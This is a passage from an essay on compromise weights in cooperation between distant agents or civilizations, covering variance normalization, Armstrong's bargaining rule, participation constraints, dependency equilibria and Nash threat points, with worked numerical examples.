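Say that the smaller amount is one cake, and that the two flavors are equally likely. An agent's utility is 2 for each cake of its favorite flavor and 1 for each cake of the other. There are three ways to proceed:

- **No compromise.** Each agent sends itself one cake, worth 2 or 1 depending on the flavor. Each expects 1.5.
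- **New weights on day two.** Suppose the machine makes vanilla. Variance normalization now gives agent 1 twice the weight of agent 2, which cancels the difference in their tastes. Each sends the larger amount to the other, and the payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4. Averaged over the two flavors, each expects 1.8.
- **Day-one weights, kept.** On day one the situation is symmetrical, so the weights are equal. If the machine makes vanilla, both agents send cake to agent 2, who gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4, and agent 1 gets nothing. Averaged over the flavors, each expects 2.2.

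On day one, both agents therefore want to fix the weights and keep them, but on day two one of them would do better to refuse. With a vanilla machine, agent 1 ends with 0 and could have had 1 by acting alone. Both agents would then accept only weights that give agent 1 between 1.67 and 2.4 times the weight of agent 2, which rules out the equal weights of day one.

The agents might compromise by agreeing on day one but promising that nobody will end up below what they could have had alone on day two. With vanilla, agent 2 would then have to send cake to agent 1 five times out of six, leaving agent 1 with 1 and agent 2 with about 2.73. Each would expect about 1.87 on day one, and no symmetrical plan that keeps the promise does better. In this example, applying the participation constraint on day two lowers each agent's expected score by about a third of a point, nearly half of the 0.7 they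 could have gained by cooperating.

Oesterheld concludes that the parties should commit early and be "updateless", meaning they keep to the policy that looked best before they learned their situation. Information that would shift the weights is then potentially harmful, and Oesterheld suggests convincing cooperators to become updateless before they come across it. Gloor makes a similar argument using two brothers who share a pizza. If they had agreed on a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might well have chosen to give the hungrier one more, and each would have expected to do better than with equal halves.

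MacAskill and colleagues also want the scale fixed in advance, for other reasons. If a person recomputes it for each decision, the recommendations can run in a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. If the scale changes as the person learns, they can face choices they already know they will regret. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compute the variances once, from the person's prior, the probabilities they started with.

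### Whether ignorance is ever equal

Treutlein replies that the parties always have some beliefs. Even a party that is updateless, or that knows very little about cooperation in large worlds, can use its beliefs to judge whether it is likely to gain from a compromise. A rational party that expects to lose will not join.

The reply does not affect the cake maker example, since both agents expect to gain on day one. Treutlein's model also assumes that parties can bind themselves to a compromise, or that they never learn enough to change their minds. So the reply rules out skipping the test, as the strongest form of this view would, but it does not rule out applying the test early.

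How early the agents must make the deal then depends on how lopsided their beliefs are. Suppose agent 1 thinks that the machine will make strawberry with probability q. Keeping the day-one weights gives agent 1 an expected 4.4q, while going alone gives 1 + q, so agent 1 gains if q is above about 0.29. Similarly, agent 2 gains if q is below about 0.71. Both agents can therefore want the deal even when the odds are somewhat uneven, but outside these limits one of them will refuse even on day one.

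In the CLR post, Gloor doubts that people are ever in a position like day one. Even those who have hardly thought about the question may already have a rough idea whether their values would do well out of such a commitment. Someone who commits on a hunch that they will end up on the winning side cannot expect people without that hunch to do the same. Gloor also doubts that people would follow through after learning that they had lost. I find the worry about hunches more serious, because it applies even to agents with perfect self-control.

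Oesterheld has a partial answer. In a large universe, a party's expected gains would not change much unless it had broad and reliable knowledge of distant decisions, so the weights probably would not shift a lot once the parties had accounted for a few basic factors. If that is right, the timing of the test matters less in practice than in the story, and a party cannot use future luck to excuse a rule that already looks bad for it.

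### Rules that fail with full knowledge

Treutlein also gives an example (Example 7) in which variance normalization leaves a party worse off. Two players have two actions each, and the payoffs from their actions add up. The four outcomes, with player 1's utility first, are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). If the players act separately, the outcome is (0, 0). If all four outcomes count as equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so the normalized weights are equal. The sum is then largest at (−1, 3), where player 1 is worse off by 1 than at (0, 0).

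This shows that variance normalization can break a participation constraint, but the example is weaker than it looks. None of the four outcomes gives player 1 more than 0, so no mutually beneficial trade was possible. Elsewhere Treutlein assumes that everyone can gain, because parties who can't gain have no reason to take part. A better test would use a game that meets this assumption.

Let player 1 choose between the payoffs (0, 0) and (−2, 3), and let player 2 choose between (0, 0) and (1, −1). Each player's total payoff is again the sum of their payoffs from the two choices. Each player can help the other only by lowering their own payoff, and neither would do so without an agreement, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If player 2 always helps and player 1 helps with probability 0.4, each has an expected payoff of 0.2.

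Variance normalization misses this. Across the four outcomes, the variance of player 1's utility is 1.25 and that of player 2's is 2.5, so player 2's weight is about 0.71 times player 1's. At that ratio both players should help every time, which gives (−1, 2). (Treutlein's calculation in Example 7 divides by the variance where equalizing variances would require dividing by the standard deviation. There it makes no difference. Here it would lower the ratio to 0.5 and give (1, −1), so that player 2 would lose instead.)

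The only admissible ratio is 2/3. Below it, player 1 never helps. Above it, player 1 always helps, and player 2 may also stop helping. At 2/3, the weighted sum is the same however often player 1 helps, so the players need another rule to choose a frequency between one third and one half, where neither loses.

The failure is partly due to the game's small size. A ratio of 0.71 is close to 0.67, and with many small decisions instead of two large ones, such a small error would usually matter little. But the failure also occurs with Alice and Bob, whose frontier is smooth. If every way of splitting each person's resources is equally likely, the variance of Alice's utility is about 10.4 and that of Bob's is about 1.67. Then r is 2.5, above the limit of 2.24. The outcome is (8.75, 5), but Alice would have had 10 alone. Other assumptions about which splits are likely would give other numbers, which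 is a problem for parties who must choose their assumptions separately.

### Scaling from the disagreement point

One response is to include the disagreement point in the normalization. Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) introduces this idea with a slug that owns perhaps one leaf and a republic that spans the galaxy. Range normalization would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to the slug, which the republic would never accept. Armstrong's rule, the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, scales each party's utility so that its disagreement payoff is 0 and the payoff it would get if it controlled everyone's choices is 1. The parties then maximize the sum. The republic gets a huge weight because it could gain at most a leaf, and the slug gets a tiny one because it could gain a galaxy.

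In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets the scale as how much utility a party would give up to move from the default to full control. Range normalization corresponds to a stranger quantity, how much utility a party would give up to take control away from its worst enemy. Variance normalization does not fit this framework.

The rule fixes the example of the beggar and the millionaire. The millionaire could gain at most 1 and the beggar at most 1,000, so the millionaire's weight is a thousand times the beggar's. The millionaire ends with about 1,000.9995 and the beggar with about 1.001, so both gain, though the beggar barely does.

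This approach works less well for Alice and Bob. Alice could go from 10 to 15, a gain of 5, and Bob from 3.16 to 7.63, a gain of 4.47. This makes r about 1.12, and the outcome is (13.75, 2.24). Bob ends up with almost a third less than the 3.16 he had alone.

Armstrong knows that the rule can make a party lose and defends it on the same grounds as the early test. Suppose you don't know whom you will meet, and are as likely to face any situation as its mirror image. If the rule picks scaled gains of x and y, you get each half the time, for an average of (x + y)/2. This average is never negative, because the disagreement point is feasible and has a sum of 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same scaled gain, h, and since x + y is the largest possible sum, the average is at least h. Refusing every deal in which someone loses would be worse on average, because you would give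 up more in the cases where you gain than you would save in the cases where you lose. On this scale, no party can lose more than it could have hoped to gain.

One objection in the discussion under the post is that the rule may scale your utility by one factor when you meet a weak partner and by another when you meet a strong one, so an average of these numbers need not match your own expected utility. Another objection uses a case with lopsided beliefs. Alice has 100 units and expects to meet either Carol, who has 101, or Dave, who has 1, and all of them value resources linearly. The rule gives everything to whoever has even slightly more, so Alice either loses 100 or gains 1. Armstrong answers that the argument assumed maximum ignorance and agrees that a better-informed Alice would prefer the Nash solution, which is close to conceding Treutlein's point.

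The rule also creates bad incentives. Alice would refuse a gift that made both her and a slightly poorer Carol richer if it left Carol richer than her, because Carol would then get everything. Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that a party who knows everyone's preferences can also force the result it wants by misreporting its own, both under this rule and under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

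With a small change, the rule no longer fails for Alice and Bob: it measures each party's best payoff only among outcomes that both accept, as the usual Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Alice can then gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31, so r is about 1.91 and the outcome is (11.36, 3.82). In the small two-player game, the best acceptable gains are 1/3 and 1/2, so the ratio is 2/3, the only admissible one.

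| Rule | r | Alice | Bob | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 14 | 2 | Bob |
| Armstrong's rule | 1.12 | 13.75 | 2.24 | Bob |
| Armstrong's rule, best acceptable payoffs | 1.91 | 11.36 | 3.82 | Nobody |
| Range normalization | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 | Nobody |
| Variance normalization, all splits equally likely | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 | Alice |

When two parties, Alice and Bob, can both gain, the changed rule always gives admissible weights. On the new scale, 1 is the most that either can gain in an outcome both accept. Alice's ideal among those outcomes gives her 1 and Bob at least 0, so it scores at least 1 in total, and so does the highest-scoring outcome. If the highest-scoring outcome left Alice with a loss, every point on the straight line from it to her ideal would be feasible and score at least 1. At some point on that line Alice's gain would be exactly 0, so Bob's gain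 would be the whole score. Both accept that point, so Bob's gain there could not be more than 1 and would have to be exactly 1. This is possible only if the whole line scores 1, so the outcome where Alice loses would only tie with acceptable ones.

Such ties occur when the frontier is a straight line. Nalebuff (2019) notes that scaling each party's maximum to 1 then makes the problem symmetrical, so the Nash solution is the midpoint. Every point on the line has the same sum on that scale, so maximizing the sum would leave them all tied.

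With three parties, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose each party can either do nothing, which gives (0, 0, 0), or take one other action. Party 1's action gives (−5, 0, 4), party 2's gives (0, −5, 4), and party 3's gives (20, 20, −10). The payoffs add, and without a compromise each party would do nothing. All three gain in expectation if parties 1 and 2 always act and party 3 acts with probability 0.6, which gives expected payoffs of (7, 7, 2).

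The best payoffs among outcomes that all three accept are 11, 11 and 5.5, so the weights are 1 : 1 : 2. At these weights every action raises the weighted sum, so all three parties act. The result is (15, 15, −2), which leaves party 3 worse off than if it had refused. The two-party argument fails here because when party 3's gain is 0, the other two gains can total as much as 2.

If parties 1 and 2 keep weights of 1, party 3 needs a weight of exactly 4 for nobody to lose. Party 3 always acts and loses if its weight is lower, and never acts if its weight is higher, which makes the other two lose. At 4, the weighted sum is the same however often party 3 acts, and nobody loses as long as it acts between 25% and 80% of the time.

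## Second view: everyone must beat no cooperation

Impartial weights can leave a party worse off, and even the changed version of Armstrong's rule failed with three parties. The second view puts the participation constraint first. The parties consider only compromises that make each of them better off than at the no-cooperation point, where everyone pursues only their own aims, and they look for weights among those compromises. For Alice and Bob, this means the weight ratio r must be between 1.58 and 2.24.

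The main argument for this test is Treutlein's reply to the impartial view, that parties who expect to lose from a compromise will not join it. This implies only that a compromise must give each party more than it would get by staying out. What Alice would get by staying out depends on what Bob would do in that case, so using the no-cooperation point as the baseline requires a separate argument.

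### Why the baseline is nearly unique

The defense relies on additively separable utilities. Bob's choices then add some amount to Alice's total but never change which of her own actions is best for her, so each can work out their selfish action without predicting the other's. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which no party can do better by changing only its own action. Treutlein proves that with separable utilities this equilibrium is unique, apart from ties, so parties who cannot talk can still find the same baseline.

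Without separability, there may be several such points. Suppose that Alice and Bob each want a proof of some theorem to exist, that this is worth 3 to each of them, and that writing the proof costs its author 1. If Alice expects Bob to write it, she won't, and vice versa. In one equilibrium Alice writes it, and the payoffs are (2, 3). In another Bob writes it, and the payoffs are (3, 2). In a third, each writes it with probability two-thirds and has an expected payoff of 2. If everyone pursues their own aims, any of these equilibria could result, and Alice and Bob prefer different ones.

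Ties can matter even with separable utilities. Suppose Alice's region contains something that is useless to her but would add 1 to Bob's utility. His no-cooperation payoff is 4.16 if she would have used it for him anyway, and 3.16 if she would have left it idle. Any compromise with positive weights uses it for Bob, so he gets 2r + 1. He therefore accepts any r above 1.58 in the first case and above 1.08 in the second, so Alice gets a better bargaining range if people expect her to leave things she doesn't need idle.

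Treutlein raises a more serious doubt, that some groups may be able to do better by leaving the others out than under any compromise that meets this baseline.

### Equal gains

The test still allows Alice to take nearly all the benefit of cooperating. Oesterheld proposes a stronger condition, Assumption B, under which the expected gains from adopting the shared objective u* are the same for every party. The simplest measure of party i's gain is

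E[uᵢ | everyone adopts u*] − E[uᵢ | no compromise].

Alice's gain is 5 − r² and Bob's is 2r − √10. These are equal when r is about 2.03, which gives (10.89, 4.05), a gain of 0.89 for each.

Equal gains, like equal weights, depend on how Alice's units of utility compare with Bob's. If we double Bob's numbers, equal gains require r to be about 1.91. On the original scale, Alice then gains 1.33 and Bob 0.67. If we multiply his numbers by 100, r falls to 1.59, and Alice gains 2.46 while Bob gains 0.02. The Nash solution corresponds to multiplying them by about 1.92. Every scale still gives some r inside the admissible range, because equal gains cannot be positive for one party and negative for the other. Oesterheld makes this point to defend the condition. With an unweighted sum, a bad comparison of utilities can make someone lose from cooperating, but under Assumption B it only changes how the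 gains are divided.

Oesterheld regards the condition as underspecified. The formula compares a full compromise with none, but other comparisons are possible, such as the compromise with and without party i. The formula also doesn't account for how common or powerful each value system is. If someone else with your values has already joined, the other parties are already serving those values, and you may gain nothing more by joining. Oesterheld suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each value system contributes.

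Without any adjustment, Assumption B gives the beggar and the millionaire each a gain of almost exactly 1, so the beggar's utility rises from 1 to about 2 and the millionaire's from 1,000 to about 1,001. If gains were instead proportional to resources, the beggar would gain a millionth as much as the millionaire.

### Partners known only by probability

Alice knows who Bob is and what he owns, but nobody knows such things about distant civilizations. Treutlein therefore extends the model to agents who have only probabilities about each other. Each of the n agents is in its own region and has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do for its own values and everyone else's. An agent knows its own type but not the others' types. Let p(s | t) be the probability that an agent of type t assigns to another agent being of type s.

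Suppose that agents of the same type act alike, and write u(s→t) for the utility that one agent of type s produces for an agent of type t. The expected utility of an agent of type t is then

EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) · Σₛ p(s | t) · u(s→t).

The first term is what the agent produces for itself at home. The second is what it expects from the n − 1 others, summed over all types, including t.

Now compare a compromise with no cooperation. Let L(t) be the utility that each agent of type t gives up, by its own values, when it compromises. Let G(s→t) be the extra utility that each agent of another type s then produces for type t. An agent of type t loses L(t) at home, and it also expects to lose L(t) in every other region that its own type controls. It gains if

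(n − 1) · Σ p(s | t) · G(s→t) > [1 + (n − 1) · p(t | t)] · L(t),

where the sum now leaves out type t. Dividing by n − 1 gives

Σ p(s | t) · G(s→t) > [p(t | t) + 1/(n − 1)] · L(t).

So the expected gains from other types must outweigh the expected losses from one's own type compromising. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints this inequality with the signs reversed, but the version in the body is correct.)

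The agent's own region enters only through 1/(n − 1), which is tiny when n is large. If there are a million other agents and half of them share your values, your home is one of about 500,001 regions that serve those values, so what you give up there matters little. The significant loss comes from the other agents who share your values, because your decision to compromise is evidence that they will compromise too.

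A small game of Treutlein's shows how the number of agents matters. There are two equally likely types, and each agent chooses between producing 2 for every agent and producing 3 for agents of its own type only. Here G is 2 and L is 1, so the left side is 1 and the right side is ½ + 1/(n − 1). With two agents, the right side is 1.5, and each agent expects 4 under compromise and 4.5 without cooperation. With three agents, the two sides are equal. With ten, each expects 20 under compromise and 16.5 without cooperation.

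Agents who would never cooperate in this way are easy to include because they do the same thing whether or not you compromise, so they cancel out of the comparison. Treutlein concludes that if n is large, their total number doesn't matter. It does matter whether they are more common among some types than others. Someone who thinks that only people with similar values will reason as they do should lower p(s | t) for all the other types, which quantifies DiGiovanni's worry about correlation.

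The simplification fails if there are about as many types as agents, because (n − 1) · p(s | t) then stays small however many agents there are, and an agent's own region matters again. Treutlein also assumes that everyone's beliefs come from one shared prior, which is a strong assumption for civilizations that have never met, and is unsure how much of the analysis would hold without it.

### Two types with square-root returns

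Suppose there are two types, A and B. Each agent has one unit of a resource, and the utility it produces for a type is the square root of the amount it spends on that type's aims. Let q be the probability that an agent of either type assigns to another agent's being of the other type. If every agent spends a fraction x on the other type, the expected utility from each of the other agents is

(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x.

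Without cooperation, x is 0 and this is 1 − q. An agent's own region is left out, since there are many agents.

If q is ½, an equal split raises everyone's expected utility from 0.5 without cooperation to 0.707, a gain of 41%. If q is ¼, it lowers everyone's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.707, a loss of about 6%. The equal split breaks even when q is 1 − √½, or about 0.29.

At q = ¼, a smaller gift still beats no cooperation, as long as it is less than 36%. The best amount is a tenth. If everyone gives that much, each expects 0.791, a gain of about 5%. Small gifts are worthwhile because, with square-root returns, the first bit of resource spent on a neglected aim does much more good than the last bit spent on one's own aims. With linear returns, if everyone gave away x, each would expect (1 − q)(1 − x) + qx, and no gift would help unless q were above ½.

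### How beliefs enter the weights

The gift of a tenth also follows from a weighted sum. The parties now maximize a weighted sum of expected utilities, λ₁EU(A) + λ₂EU(B). If we collect everything in this sum that depends on what agents of type s do, and ignore each agent's own region, the utility that they produce for type t is multiplied by

λₜ · p(s | t).

The effective weight that agents of type s give to type t is t's compromise weight times the probability that t assigns to s.

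With equal compromise weights and q = ¼, an agent gives its own type an effective weight of ¾ and the other type ¼. With square-root returns, spending is proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent spends nine times as much on its own type as on the other, which gets a tenth of the total.

Each type therefore favors itself by three to one. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob wasted resources when they used different weight ratios, but these agents waste nothing by their own estimates, because they all maximize the same sum of expected utilities. How much an agent should help another type depends on how likely the recipient thinks it is that the helper's type exists. If B thinks that agents of type A are very unlikely to exist, it expects almost nothing from A's help, so A's agents should give it little, even if they are certain that B exists.

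Beliefs also change which compromise weights are admissible. At q = ½, both types gain if B's compromise weight is between 0.58 and 1.73 times A's. At q = ¼, the range narrows to 0.77–1.30.

Unequal numbers of each type matter even if all agents have the same beliefs. Suppose every agent thinks any other agent is type A with probability ¾ and type B with probability ¼. Without cooperation, type A agents expect a payoff of 0.75 and type B agents expect 0.25. An equal split would give both 0.707, so type A agents would refuse it. Both types gain if every agent spends between about 6% and 44% of its resource on B.

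To choose a point in this range, Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed for players who are unsure of each other's types. This version raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, then multiplies the results. The outcome is about (0.92, 0.39), and B gets roughly 15% of every region. With equal powers, B would get 23%. The argument for using the probabilities as powers is that relabeling one type as two types with the same aims and options should not change the outcome.

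### How quickly the gains shrink

In the case with two equally common types and square-root returns, the best compromise raises expected utility by about q²/2 when q is small. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because when a partner is less likely to exist, its help is worth less in expectation, so each side also gives less help. At q = 1/10, each agent gives away only 1.2% of its resource and the gain is 0.6%. Some small trade is always worthwhile, but the gain quickly becomes unimportant as q falls.

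Treutlein finds that logarithmic returns give a different result. Each additional unit then adds utility in proportion to how little an aim already has, so neglected aims are very cheap to help. The best gift in this case is simply the fraction q, a quarter at q = ¼ and a tenth at q = 1/10. The gains also depend on how much each agent owns:

| q | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units each | Logarithmic, a billion units each |
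|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

No compromise can gain more than q/(1 − q), which is 100%, 33% and 11% for the three rows. Reaching that limit would require every agent to give both types as much as it could have given one. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gains come close to the limit. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so abundant that reaching a deal matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it. The equal split that failed at q = ¼ also succeeds with logarithmic returns, gaining 13% when each agent has 100 units.

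I wouldn't put much weight on the percentages, because the zero of a utility function is arbitrary. The logarithmic columns set it at one unit of resource, and a different zero would change every figure in those columns, though not the size of the gifts or who gains from them. The contrast in gifts is more reliable. Halving a small q roughly quarters the gift under square-root returns and halves it under logarithmic returns. So whether unlikely partners are worth considering depends largely on how fast returns diminish, and the examples don't show which kind of returns is realistic.

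### Dependency equilibria

If a compromise passes the test, each party prefers everyone cooperating to no one cooperating. That alone doesn't make it rational for each party to cooperate, because Alice would do best if Bob compromised and she did not. With separable utilities, the no-cooperation point is the only Nash equilibrium, so a compromise that involves any sacrifice can't be an equilibrium.

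*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) proposes a different kind of equilibrium for players whose choices are correlated. It is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions, which represents what the players believe. Each player calculates the expected utility of each of its actions, using the probabilities of the others' actions conditional on that action. In a dependency equilibrium, every action a player might take has at least as high a conditional expected utility as any alternative.

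Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose they believe there is a 99% chance that both will cooperate and a 1% chance that both will defect. One player, Ann, expects 2 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects, so cooperating is better for her. This remains true as the 1% shrinks toward zero, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn defines the concept with a limit because probabilities conditional on an action that nobody takes would otherwise be undefined.

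The better-known notion of correlated equilibrium also allows the players' actions to be correlated, but it does not support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It requires that no player would do better by switching actions while their beliefs about the other player stay the same. With those beliefs fixed, a player who cooperates would always do better by defecting.

Spohn showed that in two-player games, any pair of pure strategies is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends this result to many agents with uncertain types and a continuous range of actions. In this setting, a compromise is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least the expected utility it would get without cooperation. The Nash bargaining solution with no cooperation as its disagreement point is one such compromise.

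The proof chooses a belief in which the agents are almost certain that everyone will follow the compromise, and assign the small remaining probability to everyone pursuing their own aims. An agent that considers departing from the compromise must then conclude that the unlikely case has occurred and the others are pursuing their own aims. The most it can get in that case is its no-cooperation payoff, which is no better than its payoff from the compromise.

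For Alice and Bob, every r from 1.58 to 2.24 therefore leads to a dependency equilibrium, and so does the wasteful swap that gave (10, 4). No cooperation is also one, since every Nash equilibrium is. The concept leaves the choice of weights as open as the participation constraints do. It also allows outcomes that nobody would want. In one of Spohn's examples, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If each is sure of missing the other whichever concert they choose, neither choice is better, and always missing each other is a dependency equilibrium.

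The result shows that some shared belief would make the compromise rational for everyone, but it gives no reason to think that distant agents hold that belief. Treutlein concedes that a shared belief is too strong an assumption unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces that belief. An agent who thought the others would mostly keep cooperating even if it defected would have a reason to defect.

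The concept may also seem to make no causal sense, because Ann's choice appears to affect Bob's while Bob's affects hers. Spohn answers that the choices can be correlated because they have a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, illustrates this with the two criminals of the original story, who have committed many crimes together and had plenty of time to form linked expectations before the police separated them.

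Civilizations that have never been in contact have no such history. Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their reasoning could itself count as a common cause in an abstract sense. The equilibrium concept assumes that similarity.

Treutlein's model gives another argument for the no-cooperation point. If the agents' choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. With separable utilities, this means that all agents pursue their own aims. The no-cooperation point is therefore what the same agents, reasoning in the same way, would do if their choices were not correlated.

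## Third view: the baseline includes threats

On the third view, the disagreement point should include threats. The no-cooperation point assumes that parties who fail to agree go back to pursuing their own aims. But if a party's fallback behavior affects the terms of the agreement, that party has a reason to choose the behavior with the agreement in mind. Workers threaten to strike for this reason, although a strike costs them their wages. The idea comes from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extends his earlier bargaining theory to situations involving threats.

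### Nash's two stages

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the scheme in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the payoffs from these declared actions become the disagreement point. Then the parties cooperate and share the gains over that point. The disagreement point is the threat point when neither party could get a better agreement by declaring something else.

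The arithmetic is simplest when the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally. They then choose whatever gives the largest total, s, and split the gains over the disagreement point (d₁, d₂) equally. Party 1 gets

d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂),

and party 2 gets ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂). Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Party 1 wants it as large as possible and party 2 wants it as small as possible, so the first stage is a zero-sum game.

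In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, party 1 can go ahead with a project or cancel it. If the project goes ahead, party 2 chooses whether the payoffs are (1, 5) or (2, 4). If party 1 cancels, both get 0. Without threats, the project goes ahead and party 1 gets 1. But if party 1 commits to canceling when talks fail, the disagreement payoffs are equal, and the parties split the total of 6 evenly, so party 1 gets 3. If canceling also lowered party 1's payoff by one unit when party 2 had chosen (1, 5), the agreement would be (2.5, 3.5), because a threat is worth less if it hurts the party who makes it.

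### Player 2 threatens player 1

Treutlein gives an example without payments (Example 60). Player 1 can help or act selfishly, and player 2 can help, act selfishly, or harm player 1. In each cell of the table, the first pair shows the payoffs from those actions, with player 1's first. The second pair shows the Nash bargaining solution if the players use those actions as their fallbacks.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 is selfish | Player 2 harms |
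|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 helps** | (4, 4) → (4, 4) | (2, 5) → (2, 5) | (−4, 2) → (2, 5) |
| **Player 1 is selfish** | (5, 2) → (5, 2) | (3, 3) → (4, 4) | (−3, 2) → (2.5, 4.75) |

Without the third column, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is (3, 3), where both players are selfish. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4).

Harming player 1 always gives player 2 a payoff of 2, while acting selfishly gives at least 3, so harm is a bad move in itself. As a fallback, though, it lowers player 2's payoff by one and player 1's by six, which moves the disagreement point to (−3, 2). From there, (4, 4) would give the players gains of 7 and 2, with a product of 14. The product is larger, about 15.1, at (2.5, 4.75), which the players reach if player 1 always helps and player 2 helps a quarter of the time and is otherwise selfish.

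The threat point is (−3, 2) because neither player can do better with another fallback. If player 1 planned to help, the agreement would be (2, 5), which is worse for player 1. Player 2 would get 4 instead of 4.75 if it planned to be selfish, and 2 if it planned to help.

Treutlein reports the outcome as (5.5, 2.75), but these are gains measured from the threat point. On the original scale, player 1 gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had if both players had been selfish.

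### The two axioms

Nash also derived this result from axioms. He kept versions of the conditions behind his original solution and added two about the fallbacks available to each player. Treutlein states them as follows:

- Restricting a player's set of fallbacks cannot increase the value of the game to that player.
- There is some way to restrict both players to a single fallback each that does not increase the value of the game to player 1. The same holds for player 2.

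If each player has only one fallback, the disagreement point is fixed and the original solution applies. The two axioms extend that solution to games in which players choose among several fallbacks.

Suppose that player 2 in the example gives up every fallback except harm. By the first axiom, this cannot raise player 2's payoff. By the second, we can then also restrict player 1 to some single fallback without raising player 2's payoff. With harm as the fallback, player 2 gets 4.75 if player 1's fallback is selfish and 5 if it is to help, so player 2 must get at least 4.75 in the full game. The same argument, with player 1 giving up every fallback except the selfish one, shows that player 1 must get at least 2.5. Since (2.5, 4.75) is Pareto-optimal, it is the only outcome that gives both players at least this much.

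The first axiom seems harmless for ordinary options. When the options include threats, it implies that nobody ever loses by acquiring a new way to hurt others, which is harder to accept as a condition on a fair agreement.

### The case for counting threats

The participation constraint rests on the claim that a party won't join a compromise if refusing would leave it better off. If player 2 has committed to harm, refusing leaves player 1 with −3 at best. A constraint of 3 would then guarantee player 1 a payoff it can't get by refusing. The same reasoning supports including threats in the baseline, as long as they are real.

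Counting threats still leaves a participation constraint. Kohlberg and Neyman require each player to get at least its security level, the most it can guarantee whatever the others do. Player 1's security level is −3, so the agreement gives it 5.5 more than that.

The threat point can also settle cases where the no-cooperation point is ambiguous. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob both want a theorem proved. Two of the selfish equilibria, with payoffs of (2, 3) and (3, 2), are already Pareto-optimal, so whichever one is taken as the no-cooperation point would also be the compromise. If Alice and Bob choose their fallbacks strategically, each threatens not to write the proof, because writing it would help the other more than the one who writes it. The threat point is then (0, 0), and they agree that each writes the proof with probability one-half, using a shared random signal, for payoffs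 of (2.5, 2.5). Parties without contact lack such a signal, but they still know which division to aim for.

According to Treutlein, Nash proved that the threat point exists and is unique for two players. Treutlein expects that a threat point also exists for large groups with uncertain types, but thinks it may not be unique with more than two players.

Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, go further than Nash. They argue that the parties' relative power in a fight should also determine how they divide what they save by not fighting. In their example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight over it, legal costs consume seven, the stronger sibling gets two and the weaker gets one. Nash's original solution splits the seven-euro saving equally, so the stronger sibling gets 5.5 and the weaker gets 4.5. In Esteban and Sákovics's solution, the siblings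 first agree to take the two euros and one euro they would have gotten from a fight. They then face the same choice over the remaining seven, where a fight would again favor the stronger sibling two to one. Repeating this process gives the stronger sibling 6.67 and the weaker 3.33.

Their theory applies to parties who have to keep dealing with each other after they disagree, such as neighboring countries. They contrast this with a buyer in a bazaar who walks away to the next shop. Civilizations that can't affect each other seem closer to the buyer, though each may be able to do things at home that the other hates.

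### What threats do to the weights

In Treutlein's example, let r be player 2's weight divided by player 1's. The weighted sum is largest at (5, 2) if r is below ½, at (4, 4) if r is between ½ and 2, and at (2, 5) if r is above 2. With the no-cooperation point (3, 3) as the baseline, (5, 2) fails player 2's participation constraint and (2, 5) fails player 1's, so the admissible weight ratios are those from ½ to 2.

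With the threat point (−3, 2) as the baseline, all three outcomes satisfy both constraints, so every positive ratio is admissible. Player 2's threat lowers both disagreement payoffs, which relaxes both constraints. Threats therefore make the participation constraint less useful for choosing the weights, and here that choice depends entirely on the bargaining rule.

The Nash solution then picks r = 2, the upper limit of the old range. At that ratio, every mixture of (4, 4) and (2, 5) has the same weighted sum, so only the threat point determines whether player 1 gets 4 or 2.

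The weights also determine which threats are worth making. Under the Nash solution, both parties' weighted gains are equal. If a threat lowers both disagreement payoffs by the same weighted amount, the gains stay equal and the agreement does not change. A threat helps its maker only if it lowers the other party's disagreement payoff by more in weighted terms. Player 2's threat lowers player 1's disagreement payoff by six times as much as player 2's own, so it would fail only if player 2's weight were at least six times player 1's.

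### Harsanyi's weights

In 1963, Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to any number of parties. His method provides a way to choose the weights, which his 1955 theorem left open. It selects weights at which maximizing the weighted sum also gives each party its fair share. The fair shares depend on what each group could threaten.

With two parties, we first guess the weights. We then multiply each party's payoffs by its weight and treat the results as money, so that we can apply Nash's formula for parties who can pay each other. The formula gives the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai named in 2013. Each party gets half of the largest total, plus or minus half the value of the zero-sum threat game. The parties can't actually pay each other, so if these shares are impossible without payments, the weights are wrong and we have to try others.

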